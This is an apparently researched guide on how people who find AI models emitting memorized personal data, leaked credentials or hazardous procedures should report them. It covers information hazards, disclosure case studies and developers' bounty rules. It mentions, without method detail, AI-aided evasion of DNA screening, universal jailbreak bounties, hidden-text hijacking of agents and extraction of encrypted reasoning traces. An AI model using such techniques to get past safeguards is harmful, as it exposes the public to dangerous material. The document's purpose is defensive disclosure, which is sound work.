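When a model emits personal data, the finder first tells the companies behind the product, because only they can quickly reduce how often the model outputs the data. For a leaked credential, the finder first tells the issuer instead.

| Order | One exposed person | Mass exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deployer and developer, on the same day | Deployer and developer, on the same day |
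| 2 | The person, if the finder has a safe way to reach them | The data protection regulator, after 72 hours without a satisfactory answer |
| 3 | The regulator, if the output continues | The people affected, through the company or a public notice |

The report to each company should go to both the privacy contact and the security team, since either may assume the other is responsible. It should mask the data, and it should ask the company to suppress the output and look for similar leaks. If the same details are on a live web page, the finder can also alert the site's operator, because a later model may learn them from there.

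The order changes if somebody is in immediate danger. If a chatbot gives out the address of a women's shelter, the finder should phone the shelter first, because it can protect its residents before any developer reads an email. If the data is about a colleague or friend of the finder, that person should also be told first, because a warning from someone they know is unlikely to alarm them.

In a mass exposure, the finder should ask the companies whether they regard the leak as a breach and whether they have notified a regulator. The 72-hour limit doesn't bind the finder, but it's a reasonable time to wait for an answer. If the companies haven't replied by then, or deny a problem, the finder can write to a regulator with the number of people affected, the kinds of data and the dates of the earlier reports. The finder can leave out the extraction method until the regulator offers a secure channel.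 In the EU, a finder can start with the authority in their own country, which can pass the matter on, as Norway's did with the complaint about the murder story. Only data subjects, or groups acting for them, have a formal right to complain and receive an answer, so a finder's letter is a tip that the regulator may decide not to pursue.

The finder shouldn't try to write to thousands of people. The GDPR lets a company replace individual letters with a public notice when writing to everyone would take disproportionate effort, and a company usually has more staff and better records than a finder. A few people may still need a separate warning, such as those whose safety depends on keeping their address secret, and the finder can tell the companies and the regulator about them.

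## Who should be told when a model emits hazardous technical details?

Nobody can revoke a working method for making a poison the way an issuer can revoke a leaked key, and a careless report spreads the method to more people. The person who finds it therefore has to decide how little to reveal as well as whom to tell.

### Memorized or worked out

A finder who sees a model produce a dangerous procedure usually can't tell whether the model memorized it, because models can also combine ordinary chemistry, biology and engineering into instructions that no single document contains. To compare the output with its source, the finder would have to track down the dangerous document, and would then have a second copy of the hazardous information.

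Whether the model memorized the details or worked them out affects how the developer can fix the problem. If the model memorized a document, staff can look for it in the training data, keep it out of the next model and block text that matches it. If the model worked out the procedure itself, removing one document changes little, and the developer has to make the model refuse requests about the whole subject. Memorized instructions are probably more dangerous on average, since a specialist may have written and tested them, while a model that improvises can make mistakes a novice wouldn't notice.

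The finder doesn't have to establish where the model got the details before reporting them, and a government may not care. In 1979 the United States went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, said he had pieced it together from unclassified sources. The government argued that the law made the information secret wherever he had got it, and a judge blocked the article. The order couldn't stop everyone else from working out the same information from public sources. About six months later a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case.

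### The argument over dangerous knowledge

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) gave the problem its usual name in *Information Hazards*. He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and could cause harm or help someone cause it. Two of his categories apply to a finder's report. A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An *attention hazard* arises when someone points to information that is already available, because a would-be attacker may not know which of thousands of papers matter. A report that masks every line of a dangerous document removes the data hazard, but it may still create an attention hazard if it names the document and the model that reproduces it.

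Biologists have argued over such cases for decades. The best-known dispute began in 2011, when two laboratories made variants of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. That December, a US advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The board changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised manuscripts, and both journals published within three months. Publishing censored versions was difficult partly because nobody had a workable way to give the full text only to the scientists who needed it.

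People who favor openness can argue that secrecy leaves mistakes uncorrected. In 2013, researchers in California reported what looked like a new type of botulinum toxin and withheld its genetic sequence because no existing antitoxin seemed to work well against it. Other scientists later found in tests that an existing antitoxin neutralized the toxin, which they might have learned sooner if more laboratories had had the sequence. Secrecy also keeps information from defenders whom nobody thought to include, and it fails if others make the same discovery.

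Those who favor restriction reply that only one of the two possible mistakes can be corrected. Someone who withholds too much can publish next year, but someone who publishes too much can't take it back. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) add, in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, that when several people can each publish alone, the least cautious of them makes the decision for everybody. Suppose ten people independently come across the same passage, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that at least one of them publishes it is

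$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%.$$

A popular chatbot could easily show one passage to ten people who don't know of each other.

Both arguments are strong for new research, but the case for openness seems much weaker for a memorized passage. Vaccine makers could learn something from the flu papers, whereas a memorized passage comes from an existing document that specialists with a reason to read it can usually get. They may not know that a particular model reproduces it for anyone who asks. A finder can tell them that without sending the text, so defenders lose very little if the text is withheld. It is harder to say whether the public should eventually be told about the leak, including whether the developer stopped it.

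Three recent cases show how people have handled comparable discoveries. They are comparisons only, because in none of them did a language model recite a hazardous document from memory. (If somebody handled a case of that kind well, it might have left little public trace.)

### Abuse images in a training set

A German nonprofit compiled LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to web images with captions, for training image generators. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that he had found 3,226 entries he suspected of leading to child sexual abuse material. Outside bodies had confirmed 1,008 of them.

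Thiel designed the study so that he didn't have to look at the images. He relied mainly on PhotoDNA, a tool that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity whose analysts routinely examine such material, checked matches for him. He reported the links to the Canadian center and to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States. His public report left out the links but gave the counts and the method so that others could check their own datasets.

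The nonprofit LAION immediately took LAION-5B and an older dataset, LAION-400M, offline. On August 30, 2024, it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 2,236 links removed because they matched lists supplied by child-protection groups. It called that number an upper bound, since many of the links were probably dead. Cleaning a public dataset creates a small information hazard, because anyone who kept the old version can compare the two and see what was removed.

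The models were harder to deal with than the list. Thiel recommended that sites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight image generator trained on part of LAION-5B, unless those models had safeguards. Runway, one of the companies behind the generator, took its copy off Hugging Face in August 2024 and described this as a planned retirement of models it no longer maintained, but other copies stayed in circulation. Thiel also cautioned that the images in the dataset didn't necessarily explain why such generators can produce abuse material, since a model can combine concepts it learned separately. Still, he worried that images repeated in the dataset could reinforce the likeness of particular victims.

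Thiel's way of dividing the material would suit many people who find hazardous content. He gave the links to child-protection bodies because they could act on them, and gave everyone else only a count. This worked well for the images on the web and for the dataset, since someone was in charge of each and could take it down. It did much less about the models that people had already downloaded.

### A gap in the screening of DNA orders

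Companies that make DNA to order use software to check each order against lists of dangerous sequences. In the fall of 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann were preparing a case study for a workshop. They found that open-source AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that this software no longer recognized them, as Horvitz recounts in Microsoft Research's *More AI-resilient biosecurity with the Paraphrase Project* (2025). They worked only on computers, so nobody knows whether the redesigned proteins would have been toxic.

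The researchers first approached outsiders who could test and close the gap in DNA screening. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, they worked with the chief executives and chief scientists of two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, to run the designs through existing screening systems. Jacob Beal, a scientist at RTX BBN Technologies, which makes screening software, then took on the repair. Microsoft's security staff advised the group on handling previously unknown flaws, and the group adopted a procedure modeled on the emergency response teams that coordinate software vulnerabilities. The eventual list of contributors includes 12 people from eight organizations.

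Beal asked early on whom the group could safely tell. The group decided that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to be included. Beal said "there's no point in trying to erect a door behind them". A finder can adapt this test to memorized text. A specialist who could have written the dangerous procedure learns almost nothing by reading it, but a curious friend or a junior support employee may learn a lot. The specialist is also the one who can judge whether the procedure is correct.

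The group published a first account, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, in December 2024, more than a year after the discovery. The full paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), appeared in *Science* on October 2, 2025. By then the group had developed and deployed updated screening algorithms. Particle News, a news aggregator, reports that the repair took 10 months of work with the software makers, the only figure available. It also reports that three of the four software providers installed the updates, and that about 3% of the variants most likely to work still got past the software. The two years from discovery to full publication are about eight times the 90 days that software vendors have usually had to fix a flaw before it is disclosed.

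*Science* also agreed to an unusual arrangement for restricting access to some of the material, which was missing in the bird flu dispute. The paper describes the flaw and the repair, but some of the data and code are available only through the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. Horvitz explains in a blog post, *When AI Meets Biology* (2025), that the group sorted its material into tiers by how dangerous it was. Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and a committee of experts reviews each request. Approved applicants sign a usage agreement with confidentiality terms. The arrangement also provides for releasing material once it is no longer dangerous, and for another organization to take over if IBBIS closes.

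The DNA case is an encouraging precedent, but its circumstances were favorable. A few companies controlled the screening, and Microsoft's chief scientific officer could reach their chief executives. An ordinary user who reports a dangerous answer has no such access. Vendors could also patch the flaw, but a memorized procedure has no equivalent fix outside the model.

### Weaknesses in encryption

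Whether to publish or withhold details can depend on who would be hurt. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on July 28, 2026, described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with a model's help, neither of which affected any system in use. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher.

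The company treated later findings very differently. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and declined to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. According to the statement, the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are built to withstand future quantum computers.

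These weaknesses came from new mathematical work, not memorized text. No one can revoke knowledge of them, any more than of a recipe for poison. But defenders can make that knowledge useless by switching to other encryption, and delay gives them time to do so. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Keeping a recipe secret offers no comparable protection, except while the developer works to stop the model from emitting it.

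VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the talks began in the summer and stayed secret for months. At least three companies, including Google, told the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models. The government asked them to pause this line of research, partly for fear that China might steal it, and it is unclear whether they all did. On December 2, the NSA and two other federal offices disclosed that companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". A day later, the federal standards institute, NIST (2026), urged organizations to move faster to post-quantum methods, in which it remained confident.

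None of these statements named the algorithms affected. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, describes the speculation that followed. The chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare advised assuming that the two main methods used in web encryption today were affected, while a former NSA official thought people were reading too much into the warnings. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred a likely target from the algorithms flagged in the government's guidance. Soghoian fears a rushed migration that costs more than a planned one and takes down important systems.

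If a finder publishes a vague warning about a model, readers who don't know what the model emitted may assume the worst, and those with enough skill may work out what it was. A short public notice therefore needs as much care as a detailed one.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser set out her position on handling such discoveries in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), the day before the joint statement, which cites her. She supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use and people need time to prepare. She opposes slowing the research itself, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports this point. She also argues that cryptography earns confidence by surviving attacks. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells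 encryption products.

Her argument about scrutiny applies only in part to hazardous text. Designers can replace a cipher that researchers break, but nobody can redesign a toxin to make its recipe harmless. Model safeguards are more like ciphers, since developers can improve them after outsiders get past them. So it makes sense to encourage people to test whether models emit dangerous text while keeping the text itself out of circulation.

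### Where to take a report

| What the model produced | First contact | Who else may need to know |
|---|---|---|
| A sexual image of a child | A child-protection hotline or the police | The developer, without the image |
| A dangerous biological, chemical or nuclear procedure | The developer's safety team | A government AI institute, if the developer doesn't act |
| A document marked as classified | The developer's safety team | The agency that appears to have issued it |
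| An unpublished flaw in software or encryption | The maker of the affected product, or CERT/CC | The model's developer |

Whoever finds hazardous details in a model's output should, in most cases, tell the developer first, because only the developer can stop the model from producing them. The first message should identify the conversation and its general subject, leave out all of the text itself, and ask for a specialist and a secure channel. If a different company deploys the product, that company may hold the conversation records instead of the developer and should get the same message.

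When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer has no record of the output. The finder therefore has to give the specialist enough detail to reproduce it, which is a good reason to wait for the secure channel. The finder may also need to tell the site that hosts the model, because it can stop further downloads.

Some developers run private programs for biological hazards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) opened to applicants in April and offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get the model to answer all five biosafety questions despite its safeguards, from a fresh chat and without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned this into an ongoing program for its newer models and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a confidentiality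 agreement.

The program is a poor fit for someone who comes across a memorized passage by accident. It pays for jailbreaks that work on OpenAI's own questions, so a single passage produced by an innocent request doesn't qualify. Researchers must also apply and be accepted before submitting findings, and reporting a live hazard shouldn't wait for that. OpenAI runs separate public bounties for safety and security problems, and a finder can also use the ordinary form for reporting content.

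Government institutes are a second place to report. CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain both test models for dangerous capabilities and have working contacts at the large developers. They were set up to work more with companies than with the public, so a finder should again begin with a short message without details. They are most useful when a developer doesn't reply, or when several developers' models may have memorized the same page. If somebody appears to be planning to use the information, the finder should call the police. In the United States, each FBI field office has a coordinator for weapons of mass destruction.

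When a model outputs what appears to be a classified document, it may have invented the text and its markings, and only the agency concerned can tell. The agency probably won't say, because confirming that the text is genuine would itself reveal something. A finder who holds a security clearance should report to their own security officer first. Others can ask the developer to contact the agency, and should not keep a copy, since holding one may be a crime in some countries.

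Government bodies also have their own interests. The NSA protects American systems and also breaks foreign codes, so it may have reasons the public doesn't share for keeping a weakness secret. Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the agency has shut down the companies' cryptography research and proposed rules that would let it see new findings first. VandeHei describes only a request to pause. Under either account, companies that reported a problem lost some control over their own work. The conflict of interest is smaller for a memorized recipe, which a government has little reason to leave in a public chatbot, than for a classified document, whose disclosure may embarrass the agency that let it out.

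Hotlines are the best developed of these routes, because their staff have procedures for material that other people can't safely handle. In Britain, the Internet Watch Foundation takes reports from the public, including anonymous ones, and its analysts assess the material and ask hosts to remove it. NCMEC does similar work in the United States through its CyberTipline, and the INHOPE network links hotlines in dozens of countries. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that only three allow anonymous reports, which may discourage people who fear that seeing hazardous material has already put them under suspicion.

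There seems to be no equivalent of a hotline for people who find dangerous biology or chemistry in a chatbot's answer. Such a service would need staff who are legally allowed to hold the material, can judge its accuracy, and know whom to call at each developer. The government institutes come closest, and a public reporting desk would be a modest addition to their current work.

### The terms of a confidentiality agreement

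The confidentiality agreement for OpenAI's biology program covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. This seems reasonable for the dangerous text and the method of getting it. A participant who published a working jailbreak could give it to thousands of people, and the company may speak more frankly to someone who has promised not to repeat what it says.

But the agreement also covers facts that are safe to publish. Suppose a participant reports that a model reproduces a dangerous protocol, and the company adds a filter that stops only some of the answers. The participant may be the only outsider who knows that the repair is incomplete. If the agreement covers every finding and communication, they can't warn the public, other researchers or, unless the agreement makes an exception, a second developer whose model has memorized the same page. If the company then says the problem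 is solved, the participant can't publicly contradict it, and other outsiders can't check whether the claim is true.

People can be pressured into secrecy without any threat of a lawsuit. Soghoian writes that, as he understands it, the experts who know about the encryption weaknesses are sworn to secrecy and would risk losing access to information if they spoke. A researcher who depends on a developer for early access or paid testing is in much the same position, even if the contract allows disclosure.

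The other cases show that the restriction can be narrower. Thiel published how many suspect links he found and kept the links private. The DNA group named the flaw, reported how well the repair worked and restricted access to the data that would help someone get around the repair. Both let outsiders judge the response without giving them the means to do harm. A confidentiality agreement for memorized text could do the same. It would cover the passage, the prompt and any detail that identifies the source document, but let the participant say that a leak existed, when they reported it and whether it stopped.

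A finder who already has something to report should send it through the ordinary safety channel before applying to a private program. Reporting a problem doesn't require signing a contract, and an agreement signed later may also cover what the finder already knew. Anyone who decides to sign can ask that the agreement let them alert a government institute and other affected developers, and that it set a date after which both sides may say publicly whether the problem has been fixed. The company may refuse, but blocking the alerts would be hard to justify on safety grounds, since the recipients would be specialists who could act on the warning.

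The third is more delicate because even an announcement without details can draw attention to a leak that people can still exploit. An institute such as CAISI could help by keeping the prompt confidential, running it many times after the fix, and publishing only the result.

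## Do AI developers' reporting channels accept these reports?

After the programmer reports the key to its issuer, she still has to tell the developer of her coding assistant that its model emits memorized keys. Large AI developers usually offer two kinds of reporting channel. Security engineers review reports of ways someone could break into a system or reach data they shouldn't have, often through a bug bounty, while other staff review complaints about harmful or false answers. A report of a memorized key could go to either team, and most AI companies don't specify which in their published rules.

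### What AI companies agree to look at

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. Ninety-six of them, or 36%, had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 48 explicitly mentioned AI flaws. Among the companies that develop models, about half mentioned AI flaws and only 8% had no channel.

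When a policy mentioned AI flaws, whether a flaw was in scope depended largely on its label. Unauthorized access to data was in scope all nine times it came up, "information disclosure" seven times out of nine, and "data leakage" four times out of six. Jailbreaks were in scope three times and out of scope eight times, and hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model invents, were in scope once and out of scope six times. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a report of a memorized phone number has a fair chance of being accepted if the reviewer sees it as leaked data and a poor chance if the reviewer sees it as a hallucination.

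The companies gave several reasons for excluding AI flaws. Eight wanted more evidence of impact, seven considered the output expected behavior, five said nobody could reproduce the problem reliably, and two said they couldn't patch it. A reviewer could reject a memorization report for any of these reasons. The harm falls on somebody outside the product, so the finder may have trouble demonstrating it. The model is continuing text as its developer built it to do, it may emit the memorized passage once in a thousand attempts, and the passage will probably stay in the weights whatever the company does.

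Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 recorded AI incidents and 260 academic papers, and found that companies tended to clarify their rules after researchers had studied a problem or the public had run into it. They also counted 205 AI-related policy changes between 2018 and August 2025, so a finder should check the current policy on the day they report.

### Google's test: sensitive and not public

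In its 2023 criteria for AI bug reports, Google accepted reports of "training data extraction" if the finder had reconstructed memorized training items that "leak sensitive, non-public information". It excluded extraction of public or nonsensitive data. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* still had the same wording in March 2025, when rewards ranged from $100 to $13,337 depending on how likely and how damaging the attack was.

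It is hard to prove that an item meets both parts of this test. A match on a public page is evidence that the model didn't invent a string, but also that the string is public. All six keys that Zhao and colleagues got from three deployed systems matched public code on GitHub. A strict reviewer could have rejected all six under Google's test, although a key in an obscure file may still open somebody's account.

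Having the issuer confirm that a key is real reduces this problem, because the confirmation doesn't rely on a public copy. If the original page has disappeared, the report should mention that too, since the model may now be the easiest place to get the key. A private person's address is a harder case, and Google's criteria didn't specify whether an address on one forgotten web page counted as public.

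Google excluded the answer to a harmful question if the answer was already available online. That would have ruled out most memorized hazardous details, because models learn most of their text from web pages. The developer's safety channel is therefore the better place to report a dangerous procedure, even if the bounty form is easier to find.

Google also told researchers to test only with their own accounts and never to try to access anyone else's data. A user who receives a stranger's phone number in answer to an innocent question hasn't tried to access it, but one who then prompts for more numbers to strengthen the report might be trying to access other people's data. This is another reason to stop after the first few examples.

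In October 2025, Google moved AI flaws into a separate bounty program. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, it covers attacks that leak sensitive information without the user's approval, change a victim's account or steal a model's parameters. It excludes jailbreaks and other content problems, which Google wants people to report through the buttons inside its products. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* adds that an issue counts as AI-related if interacting with a generative model is integral to it. A memorization leak would meet that condition.

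SecurityWeek's summary of the new scope doesn't mention training-data extraction, but that is weak evidence that Google dropped the category, because the company described its list of qualifying flaws as incomplete. The closest listed category is sensitive data, which pays up to $15,000 for Google's main products. But the phrase "without user approval" seems to refer to attacks on users, such as an email with hidden instructions that make an assistant forward somebody's inbox. A person whose address is in a model's weights may never have used a Google product. Until Google clarifies this, a finder can cite the older criteria and ask whether they still apply.

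### OpenAI's bounties

TechTarget reported that when OpenAI started its bug bounty in 2023, it declared the content of prompts and responses "strictly out of scope" unless they had a directly verifiable security impact on a service the program covered. OpenAI reasoned that model safety problems are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". This fairly describes memorization as a whole, though a developer can block one leaked string quite easily.

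A finder might be tempted to log in with a leaked key to qualify for the exception for verifiable impact, but the issuer's confirmation would be safer proof. Most keys open a service that OpenAI doesn't run, so the exception might not cover them anyway.

OpenAI (2025) excludes flaws in a model's "behavior or content" from its November 2025 policy on CVE identifiers, the catalog numbers for software flaws, and directs reports of such flaws to other channels. It aims to reply to the reports the policy does cover within three business days. It asks finders not to publicize a flaw while it works on a fix and promises to agree on a timeline for disclosure afterwards, but it sets no limit on how long the fix may take. It generally doesn't assign identifiers to problems on its own servers, so the public catalog probably wouldn't list a memorization leak in ChatGPT even if OpenAI accepted the report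 and fixed the leak.

On March 25, 2026, OpenAI opened a second public program, the Safety Bug Bounty, for risks that don't count as security vulnerabilities. OpenAI (2026) lists three areas: AI agents that do harmful things or that an attacker hijacks with hidden text, leaks of OpenAI's own proprietary information, and ways around its account controls. The program excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI covers in occasional private programs such as its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025). It also doesn't reward, for example, reports of information that people can easily find with a search engine. OpenAI doesn't list memorized training data as either covered or excluded.

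A memorized key might still qualify under a general clause that lets OpenAI reward other flaws case by case if they open a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". If the programmer's assistant were an OpenAI product, she could describe both, since a stranger could use the key to enter a company's account and OpenAI could block that string. A report that a model outputs many people's addresses fits less well, because the harm may fall on people who aren't users and no single step would fix the problem.

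Reproducibility could be a bigger obstacle. OpenAI's program accepts an attack that hijacks an agent only if it works at least half the time. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that the top reward, $7,500, is for severe, consistently reproducible problems submitted with clear recommendations. The invented key in the sample evidence record appeared in only 8% of attempts. OpenAI hasn't said that it would apply the 50% rule to memorized text, and doing so would be a mistake because even a rare output reaches many users of a popular product.

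People can also report a security incident to OpenAI by encrypted message, but only if they share the information "unconditionally". A finder who wants to agree on a publication date should therefore raise this before sending the details. The security contact file on OpenAI's website gives an email address for such questions.

### Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and the open-weight developers

Piao and colleagues class Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft among nine "active supporters" that encourage AI reports and explain what they are looking for. Anthropic invites reports of any safety concern about its Claude models. Microsoft publishes a table ranking AI flaws by severity, and it revised its AI rules more often than any other company in the study. Meta also has detailed criteria, but it excludes problems that researchers can't reproduce consistently and pays less in some cases, such as when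 the exposed material was meant to be open to automated collection.

A broad invitation like Anthropic's helps because the finder doesn't have to match the leak to a listed category before writing. But the finder can't tell from it how the company will classify the report or whether it will pay for it. Smaller developers may not have separate teams to choose between. When Rabin and colleagues wrote to the safety address of Ai2, which makes the open-weight OLMo models, they got a prompt answer without going through a bounty program.

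Longpre and colleagues compared four reporting forms that three of the largest developers offered between July 2025 and January 2026, before OpenAI launched its Safety Bug Bounty.

| | Anthropic, vulnerability form | Google, AI bounty form | OpenAI, security bounty form | OpenAI, content form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities | Safety incidents |
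| Anonymous reports | Yes | No | No | No |
| Required fields | 5 | 8 or 9 | 4 | 6 to 9 |
| Provides for public disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Provides for sharing with other organizations | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Someone who reports a memorized address through OpenAI's content form has no agreed route to publication, and the form doesn't notify other organizations that could help. For most memorization leaks, it makes sense to try the security channel first and use the content form if the security team declines.

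### How a report falls between two teams

Security reviewers mostly check whether someone crossed a security boundary, for example by entering another customer's account. If a model outputs a memorized key in response to an ordinary question in the finder's own session, no one has broken in, so the security reviewer may decide that the report belongs with the content team. Content reviewers look for answers that are offensive, dangerous or false. A reviewer who doesn't recognize the key will see only forty random characters, and may close the report or send it back.

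The people who could fix the leak may not work on either team. Fixing it requires searching the training data, adding the string to an output filter or changing how the next model is trained. A reviewer who can't do any of this, and has hundreds of other reports to read, has little reason to keep the case open. OpenAI has tried to reduce the problem by letting the teams behind its two public bounties pass reports to each other, but its announcement doesn't mention the content form.

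Reviewers may at first reject a report that the developer later accepts, as happened in a 2026 case. In *URGENT*, Uzonyi (2026) describes using ChatGPT for an ordinary purpose and receiving what looked like another person's medical records. He reported it through OpenAI's bug bounty program on Bugcrowd, a company that runs such programs. A reviewer closed the report as not reproducible and asked for proof of impact. He filed again, and the reviewers marked that report as a duplicate. After a further report, OpenAI reopened the case because a broader internal review had confirmed a technical problem that occurred "only in narrow conditions". OpenAI fixed the problem, and the report received the highest priority rating and a $2,000 reward.

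This probably wasn't memorization. Uzonyi suspects that the data came from another user's session or uploaded files, but he couldn't inspect OpenAI's systems to check. He describes the records as authentic, whereas OpenAI acknowledged only that the output appeared to contain potentially sensitive information unrelated to his conversation. It didn't confirm that the information belonged to another user.

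Even so, his explanation of the first rejection is convincing. A real medical record and an invented one can look the same, and repeating the prompt doesn't tell them apart. Only the company can compare the output with its records. Uzonyi therefore recommends that companies do this before they close a report about someone else's data. For memorized text, the equivalent check is to search the training data, as OpenAI did for the researchers who studied GPT-2. A finder can ask for this search in the first message.

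The report's wording can also help. A security reviewer learns more from "the model exposes a third party's working credential" than from "the model gave a strange answer", and the finder should avoid calling the problem a jailbreak unless one was needed to produce it. The report should include the issuer's confirmation and the number of successful attempts, and suggest a first step such as blocking the string. A finder who also writes to the privacy contact can give both teams the same case number.

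### FLARE-AI: one form for many recipients

Researchers have tried for several years to replace this patchwork. In 2024, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed that developers handle AI flaws through a broader process than the one for security vulnerabilities. Volunteers tested the idea that year at DEF CON, a hacking conference. They received a description of the model's intended use, submitted statistical evidence that it behaved otherwise, and could take disputes with the developer to an independent panel. Memorization reports would benefit from this process, because their evidence is how often the model produces the content, and the reporter and developer may well disagree about whether that output is a flaw. Longpre and others proposed a standard flaw report in 2025, and FLARE-AI is an attempt to build a system for submitting it.

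Longpre and colleagues first surveyed 12 existing systems, including the four developers' forms and forms from CERT/CC, CISA, the nonprofit MITRE, and several public databases of AI incidents. Only Anthropic's vulnerability form, CERT/CC's form, and the AI Incident Database's form allowed anonymous reports. Nine of the 12 systems allowed public disclosure, and eight had some arrangement for coordinating with other organizations. In their comparison, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on child sexual abuse material, though Google refers researchers to a separate form for illegal content.

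The forms differed so much that a finder could reuse almost no answers from one form to another. OpenAI's security form had 7 fields and MITRE's had 53. Most forms asked for the model's name but had no dedicated field for other details that developers need, such as the version. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the finder had published the flaw or was about to, although the people who sort incoming reports said this affects which reports they handle first. Many of the AI researchers interviewed didn't know these channels existed.

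Between June and August 2025, the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including 14 academics and 9 people from AI developers. People who file reports wanted a short form, while people who receive them wanted more detail. Some security researchers in the group tested early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had found before, and the team changed it where the testers got stuck.

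The resulting form has 6 required fields and up to 30 in all, and it hides questions that don't apply. A finder can fill it in and download the report without storing anything on FLARE-AI's server. If the finder chooses, the system sends the report to selected developers, government agencies and incident databases in a format their software can read. CERT/CC, MITRE, Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took part in the design, and several of the organizations involved have committed to receiving reports this way.

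FLARE-AI is a demonstration, and nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. Most of the people consulted came from North America and Europe. The system doesn't prepare reports for regulators, so anyone who wants to notify a data protection authority has to do it separately. Its designers recognize that a collection of unrepaired flaws could attract attackers, which is partly why the system doesn't keep reports by default.

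Sending one report to ten organizations through FLARE-AI is useful if the report describes an extraction flaw, but if it contains a working key or somebody's address, it creates ten more copies of that data. The form's opening questions divert people who have found abuse material, but they don't cover credentials, personal data or hazardous details. The finder should therefore send only the masked record through FLARE-AI and give the full item to the one recipient that needs it.

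### Reporting one flaw to many companies

Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw, although several of the eight coordination arrangements in their survey belong to developers. Two recent disclosures, neither involving memorization, show what happens when finders have to contact the companies themselves.

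In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) found that somebody watching the encrypted traffic between a user and a chatbot could often tell what the conversation was about. In June 2025 they began notifying companies, sending each a technical description and giving a demonstration to those that asked. They report notifying 28 providers, but the 28 models they tested came from only 11 hosting companies, so they may have confused the number of providers with the number of models. Responses were mixed, but OpenAI and Microsoft changed their services. In a test on a Microsoft-hosted model, a measure of the attack's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 92.9%. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, think this is probably enough to prevent practical attacks for now.

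The internet company Cloudflare had already adopted the same kind of defense after other researchers discovered a related leak, but OpenAI and Microsoft added theirs only after McDonald and Bar Or wrote to them. Evidently, a fix known at one company doesn't spread to the others without prompting. Boucher and others had less success with an earlier report. Piao and colleagues recall that commercial providers responded little when told about a flaw in their language software, and most didn't fix it at the time.

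The other disclosure concerned hidden reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google return these steps to customers' software only in encrypted form. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues found a way to read these steps at all three companies (*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, 2026). Another researcher, Green, had already described a related weakness, but the companies' systems were still vulnerable to the new attack in July 2026. The team disclosed the problem to the companies and proposed fixes.

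Software developers were also at risk, because they had posted logs of their AI sessions online without knowing what the encrypted parts contained. Panfilov and colleagues recovered 182 credentials and 367 pieces of personal information from 315,320 of these encrypted blocks. A fix by Anthropic, OpenAI or Google can stop more people from reading the logs, but others may already have read them, so the affected owners still have to replace their credentials. The paper includes advice for people who may have exposed their information this way.

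A finder who has seen several models output the same item should send each developer a masked report and say which other developers have received it. But it isn't worth testing every popular model for a real person's address to find out which other developers need a warning, since each test could create another copy of the address. The finder can instead test the other models with a harmless passage from the same web page, or ask CERT/CC to contact their developers.

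## What can a developer do to stop the leak?

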